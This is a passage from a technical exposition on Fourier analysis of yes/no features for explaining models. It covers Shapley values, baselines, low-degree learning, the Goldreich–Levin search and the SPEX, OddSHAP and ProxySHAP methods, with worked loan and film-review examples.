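Banakh and Michno prove a relation, first observed by Guillermo Owen, that explains the difference. If each feature is independently a "yes" with probability p, a feature's influence depends on p. Its average over all p from 0 to 1 equals the feature's influence under the Shapley distribution, in which the number of yeses is uniform from 0 to n and all inputs with the same number of yeses are equally likely. For a monotone decision, this average is the ordinary Shapley value when the outputs are 0 and 1, and half the Shapley value when they are −1 and +1, as here. If a decision requires ten conditions, each condition's influence is p⁹, which averages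 to 1/10. Under uniform inputs, p is ½ and the influence is 1/512.

This average can differ from the Shapley value when the function is not monotone, because influence ignores the direction of each change, while the Shapley value averages signed changes. For a parity function, the average influence is 1 for every feature. If each feature is kept with probability p, unmasking one of the s features of a parity function changes the output by 2(2p − 1)^(s−1) on average. Averaged over p, this is 2/s when s is odd. When s is even, the change at p cancels the change at 1 − p, so even-sized sets contribute nothing to the Shapley value.

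### The choice of value function

The Shapley values of a model's output also depend on what replaces a masked feature. The lender in the earlier example approves only men with a steady income and women without one. Its decision is x₁x₂, where x₁ is +1 for a man and x₂ is +1 for a steady income. The lender approves this applicant, a man with a steady income.

The same applicant and rule can have different, equally correct Shapley values, depending on what replaces the masked features. One option is to use the features of a single reference applicant, called a baseline. If the baseline is a woman without a steady income, both features change when masked, the value function is z₁z₂, and both Shapley values are 0. If she has a steady income, only gender changes, so gender gets 2 and income gets 0. If masked features instead take uniformly random values, the average output is 1 when both features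 are kept and 0 otherwise. Each feature then gets ½, half the value of the parity at this input.

Random replacement has a simple form in general. Any parity that includes a randomised feature averages to 0, so v(T) is the sum of f̂(S)χ_S(x) over the sets S contained in T. The Möbius coefficients of the value function are therefore the terms of the model function's Fourier expansion at x, and

φᵢ = Σ_{S∋i} f̂(S) χ_S(x)/|S|

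The sum includes sets of even size. The rule that only sets of odd size count applies to the spectrum of the value function, not that of the model function.

For the loan applicant who meets only the first two conditions, the four terms given earlier (½, ½, −½ and ½) produce Shapley values of ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓. If masked conditions are treated as unmet, the values are 1, 1 and 0.

The baseline also determines whether Shapley values can explain the refusals that influence could not. One example is the refusal of an applicant who fails three of ten required conditions. If masked conditions count as unmet, every masking leads to a refusal, so all Shapley values are 0. If the baseline is an applicant who meets all ten, each failed condition gets −⅔ and the others get 0. SHAP usually averages over many baselines from a dataset, and this can produce combinations of features that no real person has.

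### Do the axioms make the values principled?

The argument for Shapley values is that an explanation should divide the output among the features by giving each one a number, that the division should satisfy the four axioms, and that only Shapley values do. The uniqueness theorem proves the last premise, so the argument depends on whether the others hold for explanations of models.

The Shapley axioms determine how to divide v, but not which v to use. The lender's decision above had three different sets of Shapley values, all of which satisfied the axioms. An analyst has to justify the choice of baseline on other grounds, such as which comparison an applicant would care about.

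Symmetry and the null player property are hard to object to once v is fixed. Linearity is natural for a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, since the model's Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values. But linearity does not help when a model turns a score into a decision. Suppose the score is 3z₁ + z₂ + z₃ and the model approves if the score is positive. The Shapley values of the score are 6, 2 and 2. The decision equals z₁, because the other two features cannot outweigh it, so the Shapley values of the decision are 2, 0 and 0. An analyst who explains the score, as is common for classifiers, gives credit to two features that cannot affect the decision.

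Efficiency requires the values to sum to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output on the baseline, which are only two of the 2ⁿ outputs. This makes sense when there is something to share out, such as money. In an explanation, it does not make the values accurate for any other masking.

Giving each feature a single number loses the most information. With ten features, a value function has 1,024 outputs but only ten Shapley values. The functions whose Shapley values are all 0 form a 1,014-dimensional space, and adding any of them to v leaves every Shapley value unchanged. The film review function z₁ + 2z₁z₂ has the same Shapley and Banzhaf values as z₁ alone, or as z₁ + 100z₁z₂. The value functions z₁z₂ and −z₁z₂ have identical Shapley values, Banzhaf values and influences, but give opposite outputs on every masking.

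The axioms therefore justify Shapley values as a way to divide a total once someone has chosen it, but they do not show that the values predict what the model would do if some features were missing.

### Efficiency against consistency

Zhang and colleagues prove that no explanation method is both efficient and consistent on every model. They fix a set of functions that count as interpretable, such as all sums of separate feature effects. For each input x, an explanation method gives one function g from this set. The method is efficient on a model if g(x) always equals the model's output at x, and consistent if it gives the same g for every input.

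A method that is both efficient and consistent gives a single function that matches the model on every input. That function is the model, so the model must already be interpretable. The theorem therefore nearly restates the definitions, and it applies to any simple explanation, whether or not it uses Shapley values.

In a second theorem, Zhang and colleagues bound the trade-off between error and inconsistency. Suppose a method divides the inputs into regions and uses a different interpretable function on each. Inconsistency is the total distance of these functions from their average. If the average also counts as interpretable, the functions' total error plus their inconsistency is at least the error of the best single interpretable function. For the film review, the best additive function is z₁, with a root-mean-square error of 2. A method can reduce its error by giving different explanations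 for different maskings, but the sum of its error and inconsistency will still be at least 2.

SHAP is efficient at the original input. For the film review, its surrogate starts from the fully masked score of 1 and adds 2 if "never" is kept, which gives 2 + z₁. This is exact for the full sentence and the fully masked one, but off by 4 when only one of the two words is kept. The mean squared error is 8 and the variance of the score is 5, so R² is −0.6, an example of the negative R² noted earlier. Using z₁ alone raises R² to 0.2 but is no longer exact at the original input.

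Zhang and colleagues measured the error of explanations as the sum of squared differences from the true Fourier coefficients on sets of up to three features. On film reviews, the error was 1.390 for SHAP and 0.174 for Harmonica, which fits these coefficients by regression on random masks. On photographs, it was 2.023 for SHAP and 0.246 for Harmonica. Harmonica was designed to recover these coefficients, while SHAP cannot represent pairs or triples, so the result is stronger evidence of how much interactions matter than of which method is better.

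They also tested a compromise that fits several explanations and applies each to the maskings nearest to it. With nine explanations per photograph and at most one region masked, its error was 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, a widely used method based on a network's gradients.

### FourierSHAP: one spectrum for many explanations

Calculating a Shapley value from its definition requires all 2ⁿ outputs. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) presents FourierSHAP, a method that avoids this for models with yes/no features and a sparse spectrum. It uses queries to find an approximate Fourier expansion once per model, then calculates Shapley values for any input directly from that expansion.

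The second step uses a formula for a single parity function χ_S and a single baseline b. Let d be the number of features in S on which the explained input differs from b. Going from b to the input flips the sign of the parity d times. If d is even, the parity doesn't change, and every feature's Shapley value is zero. If d is odd, the parity changes by −2χ_S(b), and each of the d differing features receives −2χ_S(b)/d. FourierSHAP multiplies these values by the coefficient of S, adds the results over all k coefficients, and averages over a dataset D of baselines.

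Computing the Shapley values for one input takes time proportional to n·|D|·k, where n is the number of features, |D| the number of baselines and k the number of coefficients. With 100 features, 100 baselines and 1,000 coefficients, that is about 10 million operations. The Shapley values are exact if the expansion is exact, as it can be for decision trees. A tree of depth d has at most about 4^d nonzero coefficients, and an algorithm can calculate them from the tree's structure. For a neural network, the expansion is an approximation, and its errors carry over to the Shapley values.

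Gorji and colleagues tested FourierSHAP on three protein datasets and one on graphics processor performance, with 13 to 236 yes/no features. They trained neural networks on two of the datasets and ensembles of trees on the other two. Once it had the Fourier expansion, FourierSHAP ran 10 to 10,000 times faster than LinRegShap, an improved version of the standard sampling method KernelSHAP. On the neural networks, it was also 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLIFT, which needs access to the network's internal activations. These comparisons use running times on a single graphics processor and exclude the search for the coefficients, which usually takes the longest. The speed-up is therefore useful when someone needs to explain many outputs of one model. Gorji and colleagues cite industrial applications with hundreds of millions of predictions to explain.

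### OddSHAP and paired sampling

Each run of a large neural network takes a lot of computation, and an analyst may want to explain only a few outputs. The usual approach, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of masks and fits an additive surrogate that must match the model when all features are kept and when all are masked. The fit gives more weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all features. If the sample contains every mask, the surrogate's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

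Researchers had found that KernelSHAP is more accurate when each sampled mask is paired with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the first mask removes. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this pairing helps. Shapley values depend only on the odd part of v, which consists of the terms in its expansion for sets S of odd size. Swapping kept and masked features multiplies χ_S by −1 if S has odd size and leaves it unchanged if S has even size, so half the difference between the outputs on the two masks is the odd part of v.

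In the film review, the full sentence scores 3 and the fully masked one scores 1, so half the difference is 1. Keeping only "never" gives −1 and only "fails" gives −3, so half the difference is again 1. The large pair term 2z₁z₂ cancels in both cases, leaving z₁.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that with paired samples, the regression splits into independent problems for the odd and even parts, so the even part cannot distort the Shapley values. A surrogate with only single-feature terms therefore gives the same Shapley values as one that also has pair terms, and a surrogate with terms of up to three features gives the same values as one that also has four-feature terms.

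OddSHAP uses this to include interactions with less computation. It runs the model on paired masks, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs, and uses ProxySPEX to pick out the ensemble's largest odd-sized terms. It then fits only those terms and the single-feature terms to the model's outputs and applies the formula with −2. By default it uses one term for every ten runs, or about 1,000 terms for 10,000 runs. At that setting, it reduced the squared error at least sixfold compared with fitting no interactions, and up to 62-fold on a breast cancer dataset.

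With paired sampling, m runs give only m/2 differences to fit. Fumagalli and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to be better than independent sampling, but it was more accurate in all their comparisons. The regression's running time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so they recommend capping the number of terms when there are many runs.

### Why OddSHAP and FourierSHAP rank so differently

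Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven methods on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, explaining 30 predictions in each. With about 100 model runs per feature for each prediction, OddSHAP had the lowest squared error on the four largest tasks and the second lowest on the other four, for an average rank of 1.50. FourierSHAP had the worst average rank, 9.12. On film reviews with 14 words, its mean squared error was about 400 times that of OddSHAP.

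This does not contradict the results of Gorji and colleagues, because their speed-ups of up to 10,000 times are in running time, while the benchmark ranks methods by error. Fumagalli and colleagues also found that FourierSHAP generally runs faster than OddSHAP. Each method in the benchmark gets a separate budget of runs for every prediction, so FourierSHAP has to find a new spectrum each time and loses the advantage of reusing one.

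The methods also differ when the spectrum is not truly sparse. FourierSHAP treats its sparse expansion as if it were the model, so whatever the expansion omits causes an error that persists with more runs unless the expansion also gains terms. OddSHAP weights its fit so that the Shapley values become exact once the sample includes every mask, even if the surrogate leaves out many interactions.

A fixed assumption about the spectrum can still help when it is correct. FFD-RD, one of the compared methods, assumes no interactions among five or more features. It was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree models at the same number of runs, but far less accurate on the two neural networks.

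### Interaction scores and ProxySHAP

Scores for sets of features can show some of what single-feature scores leave out. For a pair, the joint effect when the features in T are kept is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The discrete derivative of v with respect to a set S, taken at a set T outside S, is the alternating sum Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(T ∪ L). When T is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient m(S). Its average over all sets T outside S, with equal weight, is the Banzhaf interaction index, which equals 2^|S| v̂(S). The Fourier spectrum therefore lists the Banzhaf interaction index of every set S, divided by 2^|S|.

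The Shapley interaction index averages the same joint effects over random values of p, as the Shapley value does for one feature. This gives

2^|S| Σ v̂(R)/(|R| − |S| + 1)

over all sets R that contain S and have an even number of additional features.

In the loan rule, the pair effects of income and repayment record cancel on average, as shown earlier. They also cancel in both interaction indices, so the pair scores 0 on each, although its Möbius coefficient is 2.

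*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which estimates both indices without calculating the spectrum. Like ProxySPEX, it fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on sampled masks. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly and can add a correction, estimated from the same samples, for the difference between the trees and the model.

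ProxySPEX converts its trees into Fourier coefficients, which can take time that grows as 4^d for trees of depth d. A mask reaches a leaf at depth d only if it keeps certain features and removes certain others, and the function that marks those masks has 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients. However, that function's effect on the interaction score of a feature set S depends only on how many kept and removed features the path to the leaf requires and how many of each belong to S. Thies and colleagues found a polynomial-time formula for this effect, so ProxySHAP needs only one pass over the leaves for each interaction.

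The correction is most useful for single features and small inputs. For interactions among k of n features, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. With 100 features, pairs therefore need far more than 100 runs and triples far more than 10,000. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a version of KernelSHAP for interactions, often by orders of magnitude. It also worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the models for tabular data were ensembles of trees, which may favour a method that fits trees, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on language models, image models and graph networks. Thies and colleagues used ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX to explain how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 200 images and their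 captions. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX in about a tenth of the time. Adding the correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower and did not improve its explanations.

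## Low-degree concentration and the samples it saves

Scores for single features, pairs and triples describe a model well only if larger sets of features add little to its output. The spectrum measures exactly how much they add. The weight of f above degree d is the sum of its squared coefficients on sets of more than d features:

W_{>d}(f) = Σ_{|S|>d} f̂(S)²

If this sum is at most ε, the spectrum is ε-concentrated up to degree d. The best surrogate whose terms have at most d features keeps the coefficients of f up to degree d, and its mean squared error is exactly W_{>d}(f). For a yes/no decision, the sign of this surrogate is wrong on at most a fraction W_{>d}(f) of inputs, because the surrogate is off by at least 1 wherever its sign is wrong.

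### Bounds from total influence and noise stability

Total influence limits the weight above any degree. In the formula I(f) = Σ_S |S| f̂(S)², every squared coefficient above degree d has a factor of at least d + 1. Therefore

W_{>d}(f) ≤ I(f)/(d + 1)

The parity of n features meets this bound exactly at d = n − 1, since its total influence is n and all its weight is at degree n. For the loan rule, the bound on the weight above degree 2 is 1½/3 = ½, twice the true value of ¼.

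The bound can be much looser than that. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets more than half of 100 conditions. Each condition is pivotal when exactly 50 of the other 99 hold, which has probability 0.0796, so the total influence is about 8. The bound is above 1, and therefore useless, for every degree up to 6. Only from degree 79 does it guarantee that less than 10% of the weight lies at higher degrees. Yet about 64% of the weight is at degree 0 or 1. The rule is monotone, so each single-feature coefficient equals that feature's influence. Together these coefficients have weight 100 × 0.0796² ≈ 0.63, and the constant term supplies the rest. The total influence is large because it is the average set size, weighted by squared coefficients, and a little weight on very large sets raises that average a lot.

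Noise stability is less sensitive to those large sets. Take a random input x and make a noisy copy y, in which each feature keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise gets a fresh random one. The noise stability of f is

Stab_ρ(f) = E[f(x) f(y)] = Σ_S ρ^|S| f̂(S)²

Each feature of y has correlation ρ with the same feature of x, so a parity of |S| features has correlation ρ^|S|, which shrinks fastest for large sets. Flipping each feature with probability δ, as in the earlier robustness formula, corresponds to ρ = 1 − 2δ.

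O'Donnell uses this to bound the high-degree weight. Let p be the probability that the flips change a yes/no decision. Then 2p is the sum of (1 − (1 − 2δ)^|S|) f̂(S)² over all sets S. When S has at least 1/δ features, the factor multiplying f̂(S)² is at least 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.865. The weight at degree 1/δ or higher is therefore at most 2p/0.865, or about 2.3p.

An analyst with query access can use this bound to test for low-degree concentration. If flipping each feature with probability 0.1 changes 2% of decisions, then less than 5% of the weight is at degree 10 or higher. Estimating the fraction of decisions that change to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 pairs of runs, regardless of the number of features.

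For majority rules with many features, p approaches arccos(1 − 2δ)/π, which does not depend on n, while total influence grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 features, the influence bound guarantees that less than 10% of the weight lies at or above about degree 800, and the noise bound lowers that threshold to about degree 220. The actual threshold is about degree 25. This follows from the limit of the noise stability, (2/π) arcsin ρ, whose power series coefficients give the weight at each degree, starting with 64% at degree 1, 11% at degree 3 and 5% at degree 5.

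A low-degree explanation can still be long. For the rule with 100 conditions, the best surrogate with only single-feature terms has an R² of about 0.64. Adding every pair and triple raises this to about 0.75 but requires more than 166,000 extra terms, each with a coefficient of magnitude about 0.0008.

### The low-degree algorithm

Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, set out their low-degree algorithm as follows:

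1. Draw m uniformly random inputs and record the model's output on each.
2. For every set S of at most d features, average f(x)χ_S(x) over the sample. This average estimates f̂(S).
3. Multiply each parity function by its estimate and add up the results, leaving out all sets of more than d features.
4. To predict a yes/no decision, take the sign of the sum.

The surrogate's error comes from omitting the weight above degree d and from sampling noise in the estimated coefficients. With 100 features, there are 166,751 coefficients up to degree 3 and 79,375,496 up to degree 5. Each estimate has a variance of at most 1/m, so the noise in N coefficients adds a squared error of about N/m. Keeping this error to 0.1 on average at degree 3 therefore takes about 1.7 million examples. Linial and colleagues guarantee the same bound with 95% confidence by making every estimate accurate enough, which takes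 about 52 million examples. Either way, the number of examples grows at least as fast as n^d.

Almost all of this noise may come from terms whose true coefficients are zero. Suppose a form has 100 questions and the lender applies the loan rule to three of them. Only four of the 166,751 coefficients are nonzero, but the algorithm adds a small random error for each of the others. With 3,100 examples, the noise would be more than 50 times the variance of the decision.

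The same 3,100 examples are enough if the analyst discards small estimates. With 95% confidence, every estimate is within 0.1 of its true value. The four nonzero coefficients are ½ or −½, so their estimates are at least 0.4 in size, while all the others are at most 0.1. Keeping only the estimates above 0.2 in size therefore leaves only those four terms. Their sum is off by at most 0.4, so its sign is the correct decision for every applicant.

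### Logarithmically many examples

Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, proved that discarding small estimates works for every function of degree at most d with values between −1 and 1. To reach a mean squared error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

exp(C d^{3/2} √(log d)) · ε^{−(d+1)} · log(n/δ)

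random examples, where C is a constant. If the degree and the error are fixed, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The best earlier result, also from 2021, had n^{d−1} log n.

The proof starts by estimating all the coefficients to within a small b. This takes a number of examples proportional to d log(n)/b², because there are about n^d coefficients. The analyst then keeps only the estimates of size at least b(1 + √(d + 1)). The hard part is showing that the discarded terms have little total weight. Parseval's identity is not enough to show this, because it is consistent with 10,000 coefficients of 0.01, whose squares add up to 1.

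For degree 1, the reason that cannot happen is simple. A function c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ reaches |c₀| + |c₁| + … + |cₙ| in absolute value on some input, so if its values lie between −1 and 1, the sizes of its coefficients add up to at most 1. A function with 10,000 coefficients of 0.01, for example, would reach 100 on some input. The squares of the coefficients smaller than t in absolute value therefore add up to at most t, however many features there are.

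The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which dates from 1931, extends this argument to higher degrees. For a function of degree at most d with values between −1 and 1,

Σ_S |f̂(S)|^{2d/(d+1)} ≤ B_d^{2d/(d+1)}

where B_d depends on d but not on n. The exponent on the left is less than 2, so small coefficients count for more here than in Parseval's identity. If every discarded coefficient is smaller than t, their squares add up to at most t^{2/(d+1)} B_d^{2d/(d+1)}. To bring this below ε, t has to be of order ε^{(d+1)/2}. The number of examples grows as 1/t², which gives the factor ε^{−(d+1)} in the theorem. *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality* (2023) extends the method to features that take more than two values.

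The factor that depends on d comes from the best known bound on B_d. *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) reports a widespread belief that B_d grows no faster than a polynomial in d. Such a bound would make the theorem considerably stronger.

For small n, the guarantee is weaker than the older one. For degree 3, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires at least 190 million examples with 100 features, compared with 52 million for Linial and colleagues. With 1,000 features, it requires about 270 million if B₃ is 1, its smallest possible value, while the older method requires 75 billion. These are worst-case guarantees, and a function with a few large coefficients, such as the loan rule, needs far fewer examples.

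Yes/no decisions are easier to learn than scores. If a decision has degree at most d, all its coefficients are multiples of 2^{1−d}, so the analyst can round each estimate to the nearest multiple. At degree 3, the multiples are ¼ apart, and with 100 features, about 2,000 random examples are enough to recover every coefficient exactly, with 95% confidence.

Scores can take values in between, so rounding does not work. Eskenazis and colleagues prove that recovering an arbitrary score of degree 3 exactly takes as many runs as there are coefficients, 166,751 for 100 features, even if the analyst chooses the inputs. The logarithmic result also covers only average error. *Tight $L_{\infty}$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) shows that achieving a small error at every input again takes about n^d runs.

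### Why the logarithm is necessary

Suppose a model copies one of n features, and the analyst has N random examples. Two given features agree on all N examples with probability 2^{−N}, and when they do, no method can tell which of the two the model copies. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili use this to prove that more than log₂ n examples are necessary for a confidence of 1 − 1/(2n).

The log n factor remains even when the analyst chooses the inputs. Eskenazis and colleagues show this with selectors, such as the lender with eight loan products. Suppose the analyst knows the three address bits, but the eight data bits could be any of the other 97 features, which leaves about 2^52.4 possible selectors. Each run of the model gives one yes or no, so identifying the selector takes at least 53 runs. To cover approximate learning, Eskenazis and colleagues count only selectors that differ from each other on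 a sizeable share of inputs, and the number of runs needed is still of order 2^d log n.

### Few examples, long computation

The number of examples and the running time grow very differently here. Eskenazis and colleagues note that the logarithmic method takes essentially as long as the original algorithm, because it still computes an average for every set of at most d features before discarding most of the averages.

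The table shows the number of samples and the computing time needed to estimate every coefficient to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The times are for a computer that does a billion multiplications per second.

| features | degree | coefficients | random examples | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 166,751 | 3,100 | 0.5 seconds |
| 100 | 5 | 79 million | 4,400 | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3 | 167 million | 4,500 | 13 minutes |
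| 1,000 | 5 | 8.3 trillion | 6,700 | 1.8 years |

From the first row to the last, the number of examples roughly doubles, while the time grows by a factor of about 100 million. Finding the large coefficients without checking every set requires queries or additional structure.

A similar gap exists for DNF formulas, which here are rules that approve an application if it satisfies every condition on at least one of several lists. Eskenazis and colleagues prove that if the number of lists is polynomial in n, then polynomially many random examples are enough to learn the rule up to a constant error. They say that how much running time this requires is a long-standing open problem.

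### Which models are concentrated

A decision tree of depth k has degree at most k, because each path to a leaf checks at most k features. Deep trees also have most of their weight at low degrees if they have few leaves. A tree with s leaves has at most ε of its weight above degree log₂(s/ε). We can show this by cutting every path off at that depth and outputting the average of f over the inputs that reach the cut. A random input reaches each cut with probability at most ε/s, and there are at most s cuts, so the shortened tree has a mean squared error of at most ε. A tree with 100 leaves therefore has at most 10% of its weight above degree 10, even if some of its paths check 99 features. However, 100 features have about 19 trillion sets of at most ten, far too many for the low-degree algorithm.

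Linial and colleagues developed their algorithm for circuits of AND and OR gates with few layers. A DNF formula is a circuit with two layers. They prove that a circuit with M gates in k layers has weight at most

2M · 2^{−t^{1/k}/20}

above degree t. Their proof relies on a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that fixing most of the inputs at random almost always reduces such a circuit to a function of low degree. They then show that a function with much weight at high degree would not simplify in this way. The bound is useful only for very large inputs. For a two-layer circuit with 100 gates, it falls below 0.1 at about degree 48,000.

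Boolean formulas are circuits in which each gate feeds only one other gate. *Fourier Concentration from Shrinkage* (Impagliazzo and Kabanets, 2016) uses random restrictions to show that a formula of size s, built from AND, OR and NOT, has most of its Fourier weight at degrees up to about √s.

A halfspace adds up points for each feature and compares the total with a cutoff, as a credit scorecard does. Yuval Peres proved that flipping each feature with probability δ changes such a decision with probability at most of order √δ, whatever the points and the number of features. By the noise bound, a halfspace's weight above degree d is therefore at most of order 1/√d. The guarantee is weaker for monotone rules in general. O'Donnell shows that majority has the largest total influence of any monotone rule, about 0.8√n, so the influence bound guarantees only that most of a monotone rule's weight lies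 at degrees up to order √n.

Halfspaces are concentrated, but they cannot be learned from logarithmically many examples. Eskenazis and colleagues prove that learning an arbitrary halfspace accurately requires a number of examples at least proportional to n, because exponentially many halfspaces all differ substantially from one another. The majority rule with 100 conditions has single-feature coefficients that are all 0.0796, so an analyst who keeps only estimates above 0.2, as for the loan rule, would probably discard every one. For yes/no decisions with weight t above degree d, logarithmically many examples can reduce the error to about t√d. For majority, t is of order 1/√d, so t√d never becomes small.

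Parities of many features are not concentrated at low degree. If a model outputs the parity of six features, every coefficient up to degree 5 is 0, and the best surrogate of that degree is a constant with an R² of 0. An analyst who estimated all 79 million of these coefficients for a model with 100 features would find only sampling noise, just as for a model whose outputs follow no pattern. Measuring R² on fresh examples would show that the surrogate had failed, but not which six features the model uses.

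## Finding a few large coefficients by querying the model

To find a parity of six features out of 100, the low-degree algorithm must estimate all 1.27 billion coefficients up to degree 6. An analyst who can choose the inputs can find it much faster, because no function has many large coefficients. If a function's values lie between −1 and 1, its squared coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/θ² coefficients can have an absolute value of θ or more. A decision based on 100 features has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, but at most 100 can reach 0.1 in absolute value and at most four can reach ½, which is the number the loan rule has.

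### The Goldreich–Levin search

Goldreich and Levin's algorithm finds the sets with large coefficients by considering one feature at a time. It starts with all 2ⁿ sets in one bucket and splits them into those that contain the first feature and those that do not. It then splits each bucket on the second feature, and so on. The weight of a bucket is the sum of the squared coefficients of its sets. A bucket with a coefficient of size θ weighs at least θ², so the algorithm can discard any bucket that weighs less. The weights add up to at most 1, so only a few buckets remain after each round. After n rounds, each remaining bucket contains a single set.

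Suppose the loan rule uses the first three of 100 features. Splitting on steady income gives two buckets of weight ½, and splitting those on repayment record gives four of weight ¼. Every later split puts all of a bucket's weight on one side. Each of the four buckets left at the end contains one of the rule's four sets.

The first few buckets contain astronomically many sets, but the algorithm can weigh a bucket without estimating any of its coefficients. After k rounds, a bucket consists of all sets whose members among the first k features are exactly S. Let y stand for the first k features of an input and z for the rest. If z stays fixed while f(y, z)χ_S(y) is averaged over random y, only the terms in this bucket remain:

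g(z) = Σ_T f̂(S ∪ T) χ_T(z)

The sum runs over all sets T of later features. By Parseval's identity, the average of g(z)² is the weight of the bucket. Two independent draws y and y′ with the same z give an estimate of that square:

weight = E[f(y, z) χ_S(y) · f(y′, z) χ_S(y′)]

The method needs queries because this formula uses pairs of inputs with the same z. Early in the search, z includes nearly all the features, so a log of random decisions almost never contains such a pair. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the large coefficients from random examples alone (Rubinfeld and Peng, 2026, *Lecture 18*).

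In O'Donnell's version, the algorithm estimates each bucket's weight to within θ²/4 and discards the bucket if the estimate is at most θ²/2. This guarantees that it returns every set with a coefficient of at least θ, and that every set it returns has a coefficient of at least θ/2. No more than 4/θ² buckets are active at once, so the algorithm estimates at most 8n/θ² weights. *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016) credits Kushilevitz and Mansour with extending the method from yes/no decisions to all real-valued functions.

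All buckets in a round can share the same runs, since only the factor χ_S differs between them. With 100 features and θ = ½, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a total of about 1.2 million runs for 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on the size of the sets, so the same runs would find a parity of six features or of sixty. It does grow roughly as 1/θ⁴ as the coefficients get smaller, and the same guarantee at θ = 0.1 requires about 960 million runs. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) gives the general form as n log(n/δ) times a polynomial in 1/θ, where δ is the probability of failure.

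For a decision tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most s, so the squares of those smaller than ε/s add up to at most ε. With 100 leaves and ε = 0.1, this leaves at most 100,000 coefficients to find, whereas the low-degree algorithm would have to check 19 trillion sets. But finding coefficients as small as 0.001 with certainty comparable to that above would take about 10¹⁷ runs, so the method is impractical for such a tree even though it takes polynomial time.

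A search for large coefficients can also miss the whole rule. If a model approves a loan only when the applicant meets all ten conditions, every coefficient except the constant is 1/512 in absolute value. A search with θ = 0.1 then returns only the constant, which amounts to the explanation "always refuse" and is correct for 1,023 of the 1,024 possible applicants.

### How SPEX decodes interactions

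SPEX needs only tens of thousands of runs, but it assumes more about the spectrum. It needs a few coefficients to be much larger than the rest, and nearly all of these large coefficients to belong to sets of at most five features. It also chooses all its masks in advance, so the model can process them in parallel, while the Goldreich–Levin search must finish each round before starting the next.

SPEX first groups the coefficients into bins and measures the sum of each bin. It takes eight control bits, each +1 or −1, and assigns every feature a random selection of them. A feature is kept if the product of its control bits is +1 and masked if it is −1, so the 2⁸ = 256 settings of the control bits produce 256 masks. On these masks, every parity of features is also a parity of control bits, because a control bit that appears twice multiplies to +1. As a function of the control bits, the model's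 output therefore has only 256 coefficients. Each is the sum of one bin, which contains the original coefficients of all the feature sets that reduce to the same parity of control bits.

Suppose we use four words of the film review, "never", "fails", "acting" and "impress", and the last two have no effect. The value function is then still z₁ + 2z₁z₂. With two control bits u₁ and u₂, let z₁ = u₁, z₂ = u₂, z₃ = u₁u₂ and z₄ = u₁. Running the model on all four settings of the control bits gives the output u₁ + 2u₁u₂. The coefficient 2 could come from any of the four sets whose product reduces to u₁u₂, which are {3}, {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}.

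To identify the set, SPEX repeats the masks with some features flipped. Flipping a feature changes the sign of every coefficient whose set contains it. Flipping z₁ in all four masks turns the 2 into −2, which leaves {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} as candidates. Flipping z₂ instead also gives −2, so the set must be {1, 2}.

SPEX flips groups of features, because flipping them one at a time would require 100 repetitions for 100 features. A bin's sign changes if its set contains an odd number of features from the group. The groups come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. With this code, about t log₂ n signs are enough to identify any set of up to t of the n features, and a standard algorithm computes the set from the signs without testing candidates. Kang and colleagues set t to 5. They prove that decoding succeeds whenever the number of features in the set plus the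 number of wrong signs is at most t. Decoding is therefore guaranteed for a set of three features with up to two wrong signs, but for a set of five only if every sign is right. SPEX also uses a decoder that can correct more wrong signs by trying changes to the least certain ones.

Some bins contain more than one large coefficient. SPEX therefore independently assigns control bits to features three times, so that two sets that share a bin under one assignment usually have separate bins under the others. After decoding a set, SPEX estimates its coefficient and subtracts it from the set's bin under all three assignments. A bin that held two large coefficients may then hold only one, which SPEX can decode next. SPEX repeats this procedure, known as message passing, until no bin produces a new set. With 100 large coefficients, about 68% would have a bin to themselves under any one assignment,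 and about 97% under at least one of the three.

These settings take about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n runs, or 25,500 for 100 features. The actual number is 31,488 for any input with 93 to 215 features, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths. It rises slowly as features are added, reaching 43,008 for inputs with 974 to 1,992 features.

The small coefficients that SPEX ignores act as noise in the bins. If they make up half the variance of a score and are spread evenly over the 256 bins, the noise in each bin is about 4% of the score's standard deviation. SPEX cannot reliably decode coefficients of that size or smaller. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the spectrum is not sparse, and leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

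### SPEX on language models

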